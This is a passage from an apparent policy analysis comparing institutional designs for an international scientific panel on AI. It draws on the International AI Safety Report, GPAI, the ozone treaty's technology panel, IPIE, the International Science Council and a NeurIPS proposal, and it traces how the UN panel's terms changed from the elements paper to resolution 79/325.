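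The antimicrobial resistance panel is too new to show whether this design works, but its history shows that an independent panel can take a long time to create. South Centre's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025) gave the planned launch date as 10 December 2025, and the panel started about a year late. The Safety Report started within months, partly because one government was willing to organise it. Pouget and colleagues say that the UK set the report's procedures unilaterally, while the UK government (2025) says that the chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed them. Both accounts could be right if the Expert Advisory Panel accepted rules that the UK had already drafted.

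### Can governments ignore a report they did not approve?

The main objection to the independent model is that governments can ignore a report they did not approve. Pouget and colleagues argue that scientific rigour is not enough to win political support.

UNSCEAR is the best evidence against this objection. According to the International Radiation Protection Association's *UNSCEAR*, governments around the world rely on the committee's estimates to evaluate risks, set safety standards and regulate radiation sources. They do so without having approved the text. But established radiation bodies have a use for each UNSCEAR report because they need estimates of harm to set dose limits. An AI panel would lack this advantage because AI does not yet have an international standard-setter of comparable standing.

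Pouget and colleagues also cite the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that influenced the UN's work without any formal link to it. The UK government commissioned the review, however, so at least one government had a stake in it. The example suggests that a good report can have influence well beyond the government that commissioned it, but it is weaker evidence about reports that no government has requested.

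The Safety Report has tried to give governments some ownership without giving them a veto. According to the membership list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, panel members will share and promote the findings in their own countries. *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), a web page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, presents the report and names the country's panel member and other contributors. The 2026 edition opens with forewords by Bengio and by British and Indian ministers. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, emphasised fair access to computing power and data.

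This sort of support commits governments to very little. A minister who has praised a report in general terms can still dispute any sentence in it, and the 2026 edition carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. In a treaty negotiation, that would be a disadvantage compared with a summary that every delegation had approved. It matters less when a government is deciding by itself, for instance on how to test AI models before its ministries use them, because officials can then rely on a finding whether or not other countries accept it.

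### Independent of governments, dependent on a host

Scientists who control a text still need someone to hire staff, organise meetings and pay the bills. For the Safety Report, this has mainly been the UK government, which commissioned the report, chose Bengio as chair and announced that he would stay on for 2025. Of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition, nine worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five at Mila, a research institute in Québec to which Bengio belongs.

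Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat recruits writers and advises the chair on whom to appoint. It also gathers the Expert Advisory Panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises on how to make the report suitable for officials. The rules make the openness of the process subject to "any government confidentiality and security classification issues". The chair can reject the secretariat's advice, but outsiders cannot easily tell how often that happens.

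There is also a possible conflict of interest, because the UK AI Security Institute tests AI models and the report reviews the research on how well such tests work. None of this shows that the UK has changed a finding, and the Crown's ownership of the copyright gives it little control over the published text, because the licence lets anyone reuse it. Even so, Pouget and colleagues rated the independence of a network of national AI safety institutes as only "mixed" when they considered it as a future host. Such institutes depend on government money and remain exposed to domestic politics.

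The other panels have hosts too. UNSCEAR's secretariat has links to UNEP and relies on the UN's regular budget. UNEP will also house the antimicrobial resistance panel's secretariat in Nairobi. The European Commission has pledged €2.5 million to that panel over three years (about €830,000 a year), according to The Brussels Times' *EU pledges €2.5m to global fight against deadly drug-resistant infections* (2026). If the Commission does not renew the pledge, the panel will have to replace the money. United Nations University's *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) lists sustainable funding among the foundations the panel has to get right.

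An AI panel's founding rules could limit this dependence. They could fix the chair's term and the budget for several years, so that a host could not respond to an awkward report by replacing the chair or cutting the budget. They could also require the secretariat to publish its comments on drafts along with the writers' replies, as the IPCC does with reviewers' comments.

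## The case for giving companies and civil society a formal role

A panel of only officials and academics will lack some of the evidence it needs. AI companies hold much of that evidence, including data on how people use their models. Trade unions and legal aid charities may know which workers or tenants automated decisions have harmed. Supporters of the multi-stakeholder model want to give both companies and civil society a formal role, but the arguments for each differ and lead to different designs.

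The argument for including companies is that they have evidence the panel needs. A company can share most of its data without having anyone on the panel, but its engineers' practical judgement is harder to share. For example, someone who has trained large models may know that a published technique rarely works outside the conditions in which its inventors tested it. A panel that wants this knowledge needs some engineers among its experts, though they don't have to represent their employers.

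Civil society groups have evidence too. In their submission to the UN, *Consultation on the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue*, ECNL and Global Partners Digital, which work on civil society law and human rights, cited their sector's record of documenting how AI affects people's rights. Suppose a city uses a model to flag welfare claims for fraud. Researchers could measure its overall error rate, but a charity that handles appeals might be the first to notice that the model keeps flagging people with two surnames.

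These groups also argue that fairness entitles people who will live with the effects of AI to a say in which effects a panel studies, whatever their expertise. This argument is stronger for choosing the panel's questions than for deciding whether a measurement is correct.

### What each group asked the UN for

Four submissions from 2025 show how much the requests varied. Two answered the UN's general questions about its panel's design. The other two responded to the first draft of the founding resolution, which proposed 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and a 40-person advisory committee elected by the General Assembly.

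ECNL and Global Partners Digital proposed a panel of 50 to 100 people, balanced among civil society, academia, technical standards bodies, intergovernmental organisations, states and experts nominated by the private sector. If the seats were split equally, each of the six groups would get between 8 and 17, and states would hold only a sixth of the total. A committee drawn from all the groups would oversee the selection of members after a public call for applications.

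They also wanted a five-member advisory council, with one seat each for civil society, academia and the UN human rights office, and two for other intergovernmental agencies. This council would help the secretariat plan the panel's work each year. The advisory council proposed in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) would instead review the annual report. Their panel would go well beyond scientific assessment by developing benchmarks for auditing AI systems and writing guidelines on assessing the systems' effects on human rights.

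Derechos Digitales' *Written Follow-up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025) is a joint letter dated 4 April and signed by seven organisations, including ECNL and Global Partners Digital, and three individuals. The signatories objected to the draft's "government-centric approach" and feared that the elected committee could "mediate or neutralise" the panel's findings. They wanted a structured role for civil society, though they did not ask for a particular number of seats. They also wanted funding to support that role, safeguards against domination by either companies or states, and a requirement that panel members keep disclosing their interests after their appointment.

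The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) was happier with the draft. It welcomed the small expert committee and the rule that members would serve in a personal capacity. It asked for open nominations from all groups, equitable representation of all sectors in the working groups, and a clear statement that the panel would do no new research. It also wanted the panel to include "representatives of the private sector", which is hard to reconcile with members serving in a personal capacity.

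CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, asked that governments and non-state groups participate equally. Its model was ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet domain names. Company representatives would sit on the panel. A steering committee with one or two members each from government, industry, academia, civil society and the technical community would invite nominations and choose the panel's chair.

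If each sector had the same number of members, governments would hold a fifth of the seats on CCIA's steering committee. Industry would hold another fifth, and perhaps more in practice, because many people in the technical community work for technology companies. ICANN is also an odd precedent, since its main job is to keep a technical system running.

| Submission | Who would sit on the panel | Who would nominate or select them | Other formal role |
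|---|---|---|---|
| ECNL and Global Partners Digital | 50 to 100 people from six groups | A committee drawn from all groups, after a public call | A seat for civil society on an advisory council |
| Joint letter (Derechos Digitales) | No fixed shares | No detailed procedure | A structured and funded role for civil society |
| ICC | Experts, including scientists from companies | Open nominations from all groups | Every sector represented in working groups |
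| CCIA | Experts, including company representatives | A steering committee drawn from five sectors | Equal participation with governments |

Letting companies and civil society groups nominate members is easier to justify than reserving seats for them. A union or company that nominates a good scientist adds to the pool of candidates, and the scientist doesn't have to speak for it afterwards. Reserved seats give each group a share of the panel to defend. By June 2025 the drafts had moved towards selection by states, and Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) urged governments to restore a broader role for other groups in choosing members.

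### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which grew out of the panel that Canada and France planned in 2018, is the closest thing to a test of this model. The *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2019), a draft text for that panel, committed participants to democratic institutions, the free market and freedom of the press, which made Chinese membership unlikely.

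According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), every G7 member except the United States supported the plan. The US joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and build a coalition that would isolate China. The name was changed to GPAI because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC. GPAI started that year with 15 members.

GPAI's experts had considerable control over what they wrote, but much less over what they worked on. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), they came from science, industry, trade unions, civil society and international organisations, and took part as individuals. Each member government could nominate up to three experts, and others could nominate themselves. The experts carried out projects in working groups and approved their own reports. Their *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) carries a notice that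 it reflects their personal opinions.

A steering committee had six seats for governments and six for experts, with one expert seat each for industry, civil society and labour. Contested decisions needed a two-thirds majority, so if all 12 members voted, neither side could win without two votes from the other. But the committee mainly made proposals. A council made up only of governments appointed the experts, approved the projects and had final authority.

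Brookings gives an unflattering account of GPAI's results. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would do that and GPAI would supply practical tools. The experts became frustrated and produced little of use. Centres in Montréal and Paris ran most of the substantive work, so other members felt the two founders were in control. Governments had joined on the understanding that they would pay little, and the uncertain budget led to frequent staff turnover. GPAI's clearest success was diplomatic, as it grew from 15 members to 29 in four years.

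In 2023 GPAI's members failed to agree on new terms for hosting its secretariat at the OECD. In July 2024 they merged GPAI with the OECD's AI work. Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024) reported that the United States had given GPAI weak support and that China had been little involved. The merged body has since grown to 46 countries and the European Union, with more than 500 experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

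The merger reduced the formal power of non-governmental groups. Under the merger plan (GPAI, 2024), a plenary of governments approves publications by consensus. Business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community can speak at its meetings but have no part in its decisions. They also sit on a new steering group, but it makes no decisions. Experts can still run projects outside the official programme, but they need other funding and must publish under a separate brand.

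Brookings praises the OECD's approach because outside groups can see most documents and talk directly to governments. This is a good form of consultation, but it gives these groups far less than ECNL or CCIA requested.

GPAI is weak evidence that outside groups make a panel worse, since its main problems were funding, an unclear mission and control by two countries. It is stronger evidence that a formal role for these groups can be insecure, because governments had final authority and could swap a committee with voting outside experts for one that only gives advice. GPAI's annual reports also drew mainly on its own working groups' projects, so we can learn little from them about how shared control would affect an assessment of the whole field.

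### Company engineers on the ozone panel

The Montreal Protocol offers a better precedent for using industry's expertise. Under this 1987 treaty, governments phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises them on what substitutes cost and whether they work in products such as refrigerators and fire extinguishers. The panel should have 18 to 22 members, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, with specialist committees of about 20 people each. About half the members should come from developing countries.

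Companies have no seats of their own on the ozone panel. Governments nominate its members and appoint them for up to four years at a time. The members, who include engineers from industry, serve as individual experts and may not take instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups. Outsiders cannot observe the meetings, although anyone may offer information. The experts control the text of their reports, which they write by consensus and which must reflect minority views.

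Some of those engineers have obvious interests in the outcome. Takeshi Eriguchi, who co-chairs the committee on medical and chemical uses, is a senior manager at AGC, which makes HCFCs and HFCs, two families of chemicals that the treaty restricts (declaration in UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Medical and Chemical TOC Members*). Another expert's declaration, also published by the Secretariat, lists funding from the US government and an industry coalition. The coalition's recent contributors included the chemical company Chemours and the Alaskan businesses of BP and ConocoPhillips.

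Panel members must declare their interests every year, including who pays for their participation, and report any material change within 30 days. They can withhold commercially confidential information, but must then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest, because the panel is supposed to include people who disagree.

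If talks fail to resolve a conflict of interest, the panel can exclude the member from a defined area of work by a three-quarters vote of the other members. On a panel of 20, that would take 15 of the other 19. Five members could therefore block the exclusion, so the panel's willingness to act matters at least as much as its rules.

Ozone was probably an easier subject for this approach than AI would be. Governments had already agreed to phase out the chemicals, so engineers could concentrate on questions such as whether a particular fire suppressant was still needed on an oil platform. An AI panel would also have to assess how serious the risks are, and governments have no comparable agreement about what to do about them.

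Commercial interests were also more varied. A finding that a substitute worked could benefit the company that sold it and hurt one that sold the old chemical, so the engineers had reasons to check each other's claims. AI developers also compete, and one that keeps its model weights private might welcome a finding that publishing weights is dangerous. But all of them could lose from a finding that the most capable models are too risky to release.

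Excluding experts from discussions in which they have an interest works less well when a few companies have an interest in almost everything. An engineer who makes one refrigerant can sit out the discussion of that refrigerant, but an employee of a leading AI developer who had to sit out every discussion of advanced models might have little left to do. An AI panel could still use such people on narrow technical questions, such as how a particular testing method works, and leave the overall judgement of risk to others.

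### Company influence and company data

A company can influence a panel without having an employee on it, by paying for an expert's time, funding their laboratory or choosing which data to release. ECNL and Global Partners Digital would bar companies and industry associations from directly funding members' participation. Companies could instead pay into a trust fund that supports independent experts nominated by the private sector. This would weaken the link between an expert and any one company, but industry would still nominate the experts and could stop contributing to the fund.

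These safeguards deal with people, but the panel would still need the companies' data. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries, organisations that would collect information from companies and pass it to researchers. An intermediary could filter out trade secrets, combine figures from several companies and remove names before publication. The panel would then get evidence on how people use AI systems without giving the companies seats in return.

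AI safety institutes are one candidate to handle companies' data, because some already have the technical knowledge to understand it. Companies may be more guarded with an institution that also enforces rules, such as the EU's AI Office. Pouget and colleagues mention precedents in other fields, in both the public sector and non-profit industry coalitions. They also report that one participant in their workshop saw real interest from industry, but one person's impression is weak evidence that companies would share anything damaging.

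Combining the data will not always hide its origin. Suppose three companies each report how many accounts they closed because of attempted cyberattacks, and the intermediary publishes only the total. Each company can subtract its own number to get the combined figure for its two rivals. If only two companies take part, each learns the other's number. The intermediary could publish a broad range instead, but that would give the panel less precise evidence.

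Companies could also withhold their worst results. Pouget and colleagues point to proposals that would require companies to report certain information and give them some legal protection, or "safe harbor," when they did. A panel could not impose either measure, so national governments would have to pass the laws. The intermediary would also need to check what it received, for instance by repeating a sample of the companies' tests, so that the panel did not have to rely on companies' accounts of their own products.

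### Unequal resources

Organizations with equal rights to take part can still have unequal influence. A large company can pay an employee to spend months reading drafts, but a small charity usually can't. The 2025 joint letter described unpaid service as a disincentive for experts unless the panel was truly independent. GPAI did not pay its experts either. Language is another barrier. The ozone panel, for example, works and publishes only in English.

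ECNL and Global Partners Digital wanted the UN to fund participation, since groups that lack resources are less likely to join or stay involved. The cost need not be enormous, as paying ten people €40,000 a year each for part-time work would come to €400,000, equal to the annual fees of 20 countries at GPAI's current rate of €20,000. But civil society members who depended on a government grant would face the same questions about independence as experts paid by companies.

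A panel also has to decide who counts as civil society. For the UN's separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the two organisations proposed excluding industry associations and think tanks that get most of their money from industry. The same rule would suit a panel with reserved seats, because companies could otherwise gain extra seats through groups they fund. The rule would not settle who speaks for the people AI affects, since a charity may know a lot about migrants' experience of automated border checks even if no migrants chose it to represent them.

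Formal access can also bring little influence. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* reports that the Paris AI summit's steering committee and working groups included non-governmental organisations, but their impact varied and access to the main summit was restricted. A panel could avoid some of this by publishing what each group proposed and how the experts responded, so that outsiders could see whether consultation had changed anything.

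The G77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, had a different objection. In the 2025 negotiations, they insisted on the primacy of member states and wanted more help with developing their own AI policies, according to Global Partners Digital. Their position left little room for other groups, but the concern behind it is reasonable. Most leading AI companies and many well-funded campaign groups come from a few countries, so seats for companies and civil society could increase those countries' influence. ECNL and Global Partners Digital proposed publishing how many members each group would have from each region and country, which would at least show any such imbalance before the panel started work.

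## The case for housing the panel in a non-governmental organisation

A panel run by governments has to wait for states to agree on its rules, and the Safety Report needed a government to commission and fund it. A science council, a charity or a conference can start as soon as it has money and willing experts. Supporters of the NGO-housed model think independence from governments also lets a panel work with scientists from hostile countries, study awkward subjects and survive elections.

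A non-governmental panel can start quickly. Researchers conceived the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a charity that assesses research on disinformation and AI, at a Nobel Prize event in 2021, and it launched in May 2023. At the launch, IPIE (2023) announced more than 200 affiliates and a forthcoming review of over 4,500 papers. IPIE started faster than the chemicals panel but more slowly than the UN AI panel. An existing organisation can move faster still. Under the International Science Council's *Statutes and Rules of Procedure* (2025), the governing board can set up a working group without waiting for the members, who normally meet to vote only once every four years.

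Non-governmental bodies can also keep scientists in contact when their governments are in conflict. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the International Science Council pointed out that it had members in all the countries involved and called science a platform for dialogue even in wartime. The Boston Globe's *Global information wars are a threat to the planet*, an article that featured IPIE, made a similar argument for including researchers from "closed regimes". This openness can be divisive, and scientists disagreed sharply after the invasion about whether to keep working with Russian institutions. For AI, contact between American and Chinese scientists is probably the most important.

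A panel outside government could compare how readily American and Chinese models help with cyberattacks. Either country's government might try to keep that comparison out of a report it had to approve.

The International Science Council's older predecessor dates from 1931, so the organisation has outlasted many governments. Panels that depend on states may be less secure. Bommasani thought that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might jeopardise the UN AI panel's role. The panel has nevertheless kept working. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report in July 2026 and expects the first full report in 2027.

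### The International Panel on the Information Environment

Sheldon Himelfarb and the Oxford professor Philip Howard founded IPIE as a charitable foundation in Zurich. According to IPIE's *Transparency & Accountability*, trustees serve three-year terms and approve budgets that the staff plan five years ahead. IPIE's *Board of Trustees*, an undated list, names four trustees, with Himelfarb as chair. A founder therefore holds a strong position in an organisation that has no member states to answer to.

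Governments have no part in choosing the researchers, because IPIE controls both who becomes an affiliate and who sits on a scientific panel. IPIE's *Join Us* invites academics from around the world to apply online and to nominate colleagues. Affiliates join a panel only if IPIE invites them for expertise it needs. IPIE's *Membership Committee* adds that the committee advising on these appointments also recruits affiliates and looks for people from different regions and disciplines.

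IPIE's panels usually work for 9 or 12 months, according to its *Scientific Panels*. They carry out systematic reviews, in which researchers search for all the studies on a question under rules they set beforehand, and meta-analyses, which combine the results of similar studies statistically. Members try to reach consensus through meetings and peer review. They write a long report for experts, and IPIE publishes short summaries for policymakers.

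These methods suit a question such as whether warning labels make people less likely to believe false posts, because many experiments can measure roughly the same thing. The newest AI models are harder to review because different teams test them in different ways, and a developer may replace a model before the reviewers have finished.

Three of the six panels that IPIE lists deal with AI. One covers peacebuilding, and another, which IPIE launched at the Paris AI summit in 2025, covers economic inclusion. The third covers audits, which test whether an AI system works as expected and whether it harms society. IPIE published the audit panel's first report, a literature review, in August 2024 (IPIE, 2024). By December the panel's 16 experts had moved on to proposals. *Recommendations for a Global AI Auditing Framework* (IPIE, 2024) says that audits rarely involve independent auditors or provide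 enough evidence, and calls for a global framework that both AI developers and government agencies could use. Under IPIE's proposal, auditors would have to make their findings public.

A panel bound by the IPCC's rule against prescribing policy would have little room to make proposals like these. An NGO can choose to recommend policies, but a government that dislikes the recommendations may then dismiss the evidence too.

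### The International Science Council

The International Science Council has a better claim to speak for scientists in general, because its members are scientific organisations. It is a French non-profit association based in Paris, formed in 2018 by the merger of a council for the natural sciences and one that UNESCO had created for the social sciences. Pouget and colleagues scored it as one of the possible hosts for their proposed independent report on AI.

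The International Science Council's *ISC Dues Revision Working Group Report* (2025) counted 193 voting members that September. Of these, 38 were international bodies for particular fields of science and 107 were national or regional members, mostly academies of science and research councils. The other 48 included associations of young scientists. Five of the national members were ministries, so the council is not wholly separate from governments.

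Its voting rules give governments little control. On everything except money, the international scientific bodies share 40 per cent of the vote, the national and regional members share another 40 per cent, and the rest have 20 per cent. National members from the same country share one vote. A single scientific body therefore has about 1 per cent of the vote and a single country about 0.4 per cent. The governing board, whose members serve as individuals, appoints working groups and oversees the quality of their reports, so an AI report would probably not need a vote of the members.

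The council also has a formal role at the UN. The International Science Council's *The ISC and the United Nations* lists agreements with eight UN bodies, including the World Health Organization and UNEP. With the World Federation of Engineering Organizations, the council co-chairs the Scientific and Technological Community Major Group. This is one of nine groups, including farmers, trade unions and business, that the 1992 Rio summit recognised as channels for contributing to UN work on sustainable development. According to the council, the scientists' group submits position papers, makes statements and organises side events. It has no vote. Its regular access is to meetings on sustainable development, so a report on AI would need a new arrangement.

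### The proposal for a conference to lead

NeurIPS is a leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani wants it to organise debates in which scientists who disagree might find out what they can agree on. Researchers already produce evidence on AI, and the Safety Report brings it together, but Bommasani argues that nobody organises such debates. In Bommasani's view, the Safety Report's writers already have enough to do, and the international AI summits are too political. Other conferences have narrower attendance and usually less prestige.

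The proposal consists of three trials, which NeurIPS could run separately or together:

1. A standing working group of prominent AI researchers and specialists in AI policy would hold discussions throughout the year. It would present its conclusions at a special session of the conference.
2. For one year, the conference would have a special track for papers that try to bring scientists closer together. These could survey experts' views or analyse why studies conflict.
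3. At the conference itself, researchers would debate a disputed question in front of their colleagues. The organisers would survey the community before and after to see how far people agreed.

One of Bommasani's suggested topics shows how this might work. Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations set by President Biden's executive order. Training compute is fairly easy to measure but may be a poor guide to risk. Data on how people use a model may be a better guide, but it is harder to get. The special track could collect evidence on how well each measure predicts harm. The working group could then look for common ground among scientists, who might agree, for example, that a law should combine compute with test results. Governments would still have to decide how much to burden developers.

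The proposal does not define how much agreement would count as consensus. Suppose 55 per cent of those surveyed support compute thresholds before the debate and 70 per cent do afterwards. The evidence may have persuaded people, or one side may have had a better speaker. The working group would have to interpret the result, and Bommasani does not specify who would appoint its members.

The trials borrow several ideas from the IPCC, some more fully than others.

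| IPCC practice that Bommasani describes | Nearest equivalent in the NeurIPS trials |
|---|---|
| Experts come from an open call for nominations, with attention to regional and disciplinary balance | A working group of community leaders and policy researchers, with no set selection procedure |
| Authors meet repeatedly and reach agreement by argument, without voting | Discussions throughout the year and a public debate |
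| Standard terms express uncertainty, and reports record dissent | Surveys that show how many researchers disagree |
| Outside experts review drafts several times | A special track for papers, but no outside review of the working group's conclusions |
| Governments help set the scope and approve the summary | None |

The lack of a role for governments matters because the proposal relies on NeurIPS's reputation for the authority that the IPCC gets partly from governments. NeurIPS has a high standing among AI researchers, but an official deciding whether to regulate a company may never have heard of it.

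Bommasani also acknowledges a danger in seeking consensus. IPCC authors find it easiest to agree on numerical estimates of expected outcomes, so their reports may play down extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus statement could be least informative about the risks that most worry governments. Bommasani replies that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. For example, the Safety Report found broad agreement that researchers should judge the danger of openly available models by how much the models add to existing risks.

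Some NeurIPS members may object that policy is outside the conference's scope. Bommasani answers that the conference's subject matter has always expanded and that it already accepts papers on AI policy. This is a good reason to let the conference try, and the proposal sensibly uses the trials to find out whether to continue.

### The climate group that the IPCC replaced

A small group of scientists advised on climate change before governments set up the IPCC. In October 1985, scientists from 29 countries attended a conference in Villach, Austria, as individuals rather than as delegates. The World Meteorological Organization, UNEP and a predecessor of the International Science Council organised it. The scientists concluded that in the first half of the 21st century the world could warm by more than it ever had in human history, and they urged scientists and policymakers to work more closely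 together on possible responses.

The three sponsors followed this up in 1986 with the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which had only a handful of members. In 1987, workshops in Villach and in Bellagio, Italy, extended the discussion from how much the climate might change to what governments could do about it. Governments had not chosen the group's members or approved its conclusions, but those conclusions now had consequences for coal, oil and electricity.

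The US government was divided about how seriously to take the Villach findings and supported an assessment in which governments would take part. In 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP created the IPCC. The scientific council that had co-sponsored the advisory group did not help found the new panel, and the group faded away within a few years.

Governments replaced the group partly out of self-interest, because they wanted more control over advice that could lead to expensive policies. They also had a good reason, since a few scientists with little money could not have carried out a worldwide assessment. The group still helped to put climate change on governments' agenda, and one of its members, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, became the IPCC's first chair.

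The lesson for an NGO is that governments can tolerate an independent panel while its findings have few consequences for them, then replace it once the findings start to matter. A new AI panel would be in a different position because the UN already has one. It would need to offer something the UN panel doesn't, such as quick reports on narrow technical questions or studies of subjects that governments would rather avoid.

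### Money, access, membership and company data

Project funding weakens the claim that an NGO can choose its own questions. In December 2024, the IPIE announced a $750,000 grant from the Knight Foundation towards three years of work, including a panel on digital literacy, a group of policy fellows and a global summit (IPIE, 2024). The grant made some subjects easier to study than others, although it did not determine the panel's findings.

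Private funding also attracts political attacks. When IPIE launched, the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, focused on grants that IPIE's backers had made to left-wing groups. IPIE publishes information about its funding, but not always carefully, as it names four foundations as its "three largest funders". Disclosure lets readers look for bias, but it will not satisfy critics who object to the funders themselves.

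Membership fees can make a host less dependent on individual projects. They bring the International Science Council about €3 million a year and made up 64 per cent of its income in 2024. But one national member owes €603,365 a year, about a fifth of all the fees. This must be the US member, because its fee band is for countries with more than 20 per cent of the world economy. The International Science Council's *ISC Activity Report 2022–2024* (2024) also lists the US National Science Foundation as an outside funder. A host could reduce these risks by asking several foundations and science academies to pay into a common fund for a fixed period and letting the scientists choose the topics.

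An NGO also has no right to a government's attention. IPIE held two events around the UN General Assembly to meet delegates and others, according to Oak Foundation's *Championing truth in a digital world*, and IPIE's *Reports and Publications* lists submissions to the UN, the OECD and the European Commission. This shows that IPIE can get a hearing, but not that anyone changed a policy as a result. The best reply is that an NGO can work through a body that has official standing, such as the UN AI panel, which could use a good NGO report as a source. A government could also ask an NGO for a report without taking control of the text.

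Self-selection can distort a panel even when anyone may apply. Researchers who think the danger of misinformation is exaggerated have less reason to join IPIE than those who worry about it. NeurIPS attracts people from many branches of AI research, but an economist who studies wages may never attend. A host can correct some of this by inviting known critics and explaining its choices publicly. The International Science Council could also ask its members for nominations, which would bring in people who had not volunteered. Government nomination has its own biases, but a state that has nominated a candidate has less reason to complain that the panel excluded its scientists.

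Companies are the hardest problem, because a charity cannot order them to hand over data. NeurIPS is in a particularly weak position. Bommasani admits that it relies heavily on industry funding and that company employees are prominent among its leaders and attendees, but thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in paper review. This seems too optimistic, because a conference cannot hand off its dependence on industry funding as easily as a reviewer with a conflict can hand off a paper.

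Laws can give outside researchers some of the leverage they lack. The EU's Digital Services Act allows approved researchers to request data from the largest online platforms, and IPIE made a submission to the European Commission about the detailed rules. The law helps research on social media more than research on AI models, since it does not give researchers a general right to see a developer's internal safety tests. NeurIPS also has some leverage, because companies want their scientists to publish there. It has introduced a checklist to make results easier to reproduce, and it could ask company authors to disclose more about how they tested their models, but companies that found the conditions too strict could publish on their own websites instead.

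## How the UN panel was negotiated and what was created

UN member states spent more than seven months of 2025 deciding how their panel should work, and considered parts of several models. The idea came from the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary expert group that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the group's 2024 final report proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI policy. Member states accepted both ideas that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, but left the panel's membership and powers for later.

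Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated the talks and had to find wording that all 193 members could accept. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, a timetable of the talks, lists a first consultation on 17 January and five readings of the first full draft between 1 April and 12 May. Only the states negotiated, but outside organisations could send written comments until 21 February and had their own meetings.

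### From the elements paper to the resolution

The co-facilitators began with a paper listing the main elements of a possible design. They then produced a "zero draft" of the resolution and four revisions (rev1 to rev4). The versions differ most in how they divide power between governments, the Secretary-General and the experts.

| Version (2025) | Governments | Secretary-General | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
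| Elements paper, 28 February | Role in choosing experts left open | Role left open | Write assessments, give early warnings and start some research |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Elect 40 advisers | Appoints 20 experts | The 20 set the agenda and control all reports |
| Rev1, 15 May | Elect half of a 20-person appointment committee; discuss the panel's work in a new plenary | Appoints the other half | 40 members write the reports and update the plenary twice a year |
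| Rev2, 4 June | Appoint 40 members from a "closed list"; hear one update a year | Runs an open call and draws up the list | Elect their own chairs and write the reports |
| Rev3 | As in rev2, but the list is no longer "closed"; hear up to two updates a year | As in rev2, with at most two members per nationality | May also set up working groups and consult outsiders |
| Rev4 | Lose the promise that their nominations will get special attention | Must publish the selection criteria | As in rev3 |
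| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Regain that promise; appoint the members | Draws up the list, with at most two members per nationality or employer | As in rev3 |

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed independent experts, open nominations and a selection committee, but did not specify who would sit on the committee. It would also have let the experts scan for coming developments, issue early warnings and start research on what countries still need in order to use AI. The final resolution mentions none of these tasks, although the UN's FAQ still describes the panel as an early-warning system.

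The zero draft proposed two committees, one of 20 experts and one of 40 advisers elected by governments. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, the experts would have chosen the research areas, set up and chaired the working groups, and overseen everything the panel published. The advisers would only have contributed to the experts' reports, and the experts would have decided which working groups each adviser joined.

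The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wanted states to vote on the annual report instead. It argued that an AI panel would deal with issues well outside the scope of a traditional scientific body, and that the General Assembly already requires a two-thirds majority for its most important questions. No later draft included such a vote.

Rev1 came closest to giving governments a permanent place in the panel's work. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes a committee of 20 that would have appointed the panel's 40 members. States would have elected ten of the committee and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten, so neither half could have outvoted the other under simple majority voting. The draft would also have created a "Plenary on AI", a new branch of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's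 work and give the panel input. This plenary would have resembled the IPCC's, but without the power to approve reports.

Three weeks later, the co-facilitators removed both the plenary and the appointment committee, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Under this second revision, or rev2 (text in the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*), the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people. Presumably, the Assembly could accept or reject the list but not replace individual names.

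Rev2 displeased both civil society groups and developing countries. Global Partners Digital called it "a clear regression" because states would now appoint the members without an independent committee. The G77 and China declined to support it, even though it let every state vote on the members. They wanted more help with their own AI policies, and may also have objected to losing the plenary, a standing body in which developing countries would have had a large majority. Rev2 offered only a yearly conversation with the panel in its place.

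Several changes in rev3, which the United Nations published under the same title, look like concessions to them. The panel would update the Assembly up to twice a year and would need "balanced geographic representation". Alongside the panel's work, UN agencies would help countries build up their AI skills and infrastructure. Rev3 also tightened the rules on independence. It required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which rev2 had only encouraged, and barred UN employees from the panel.

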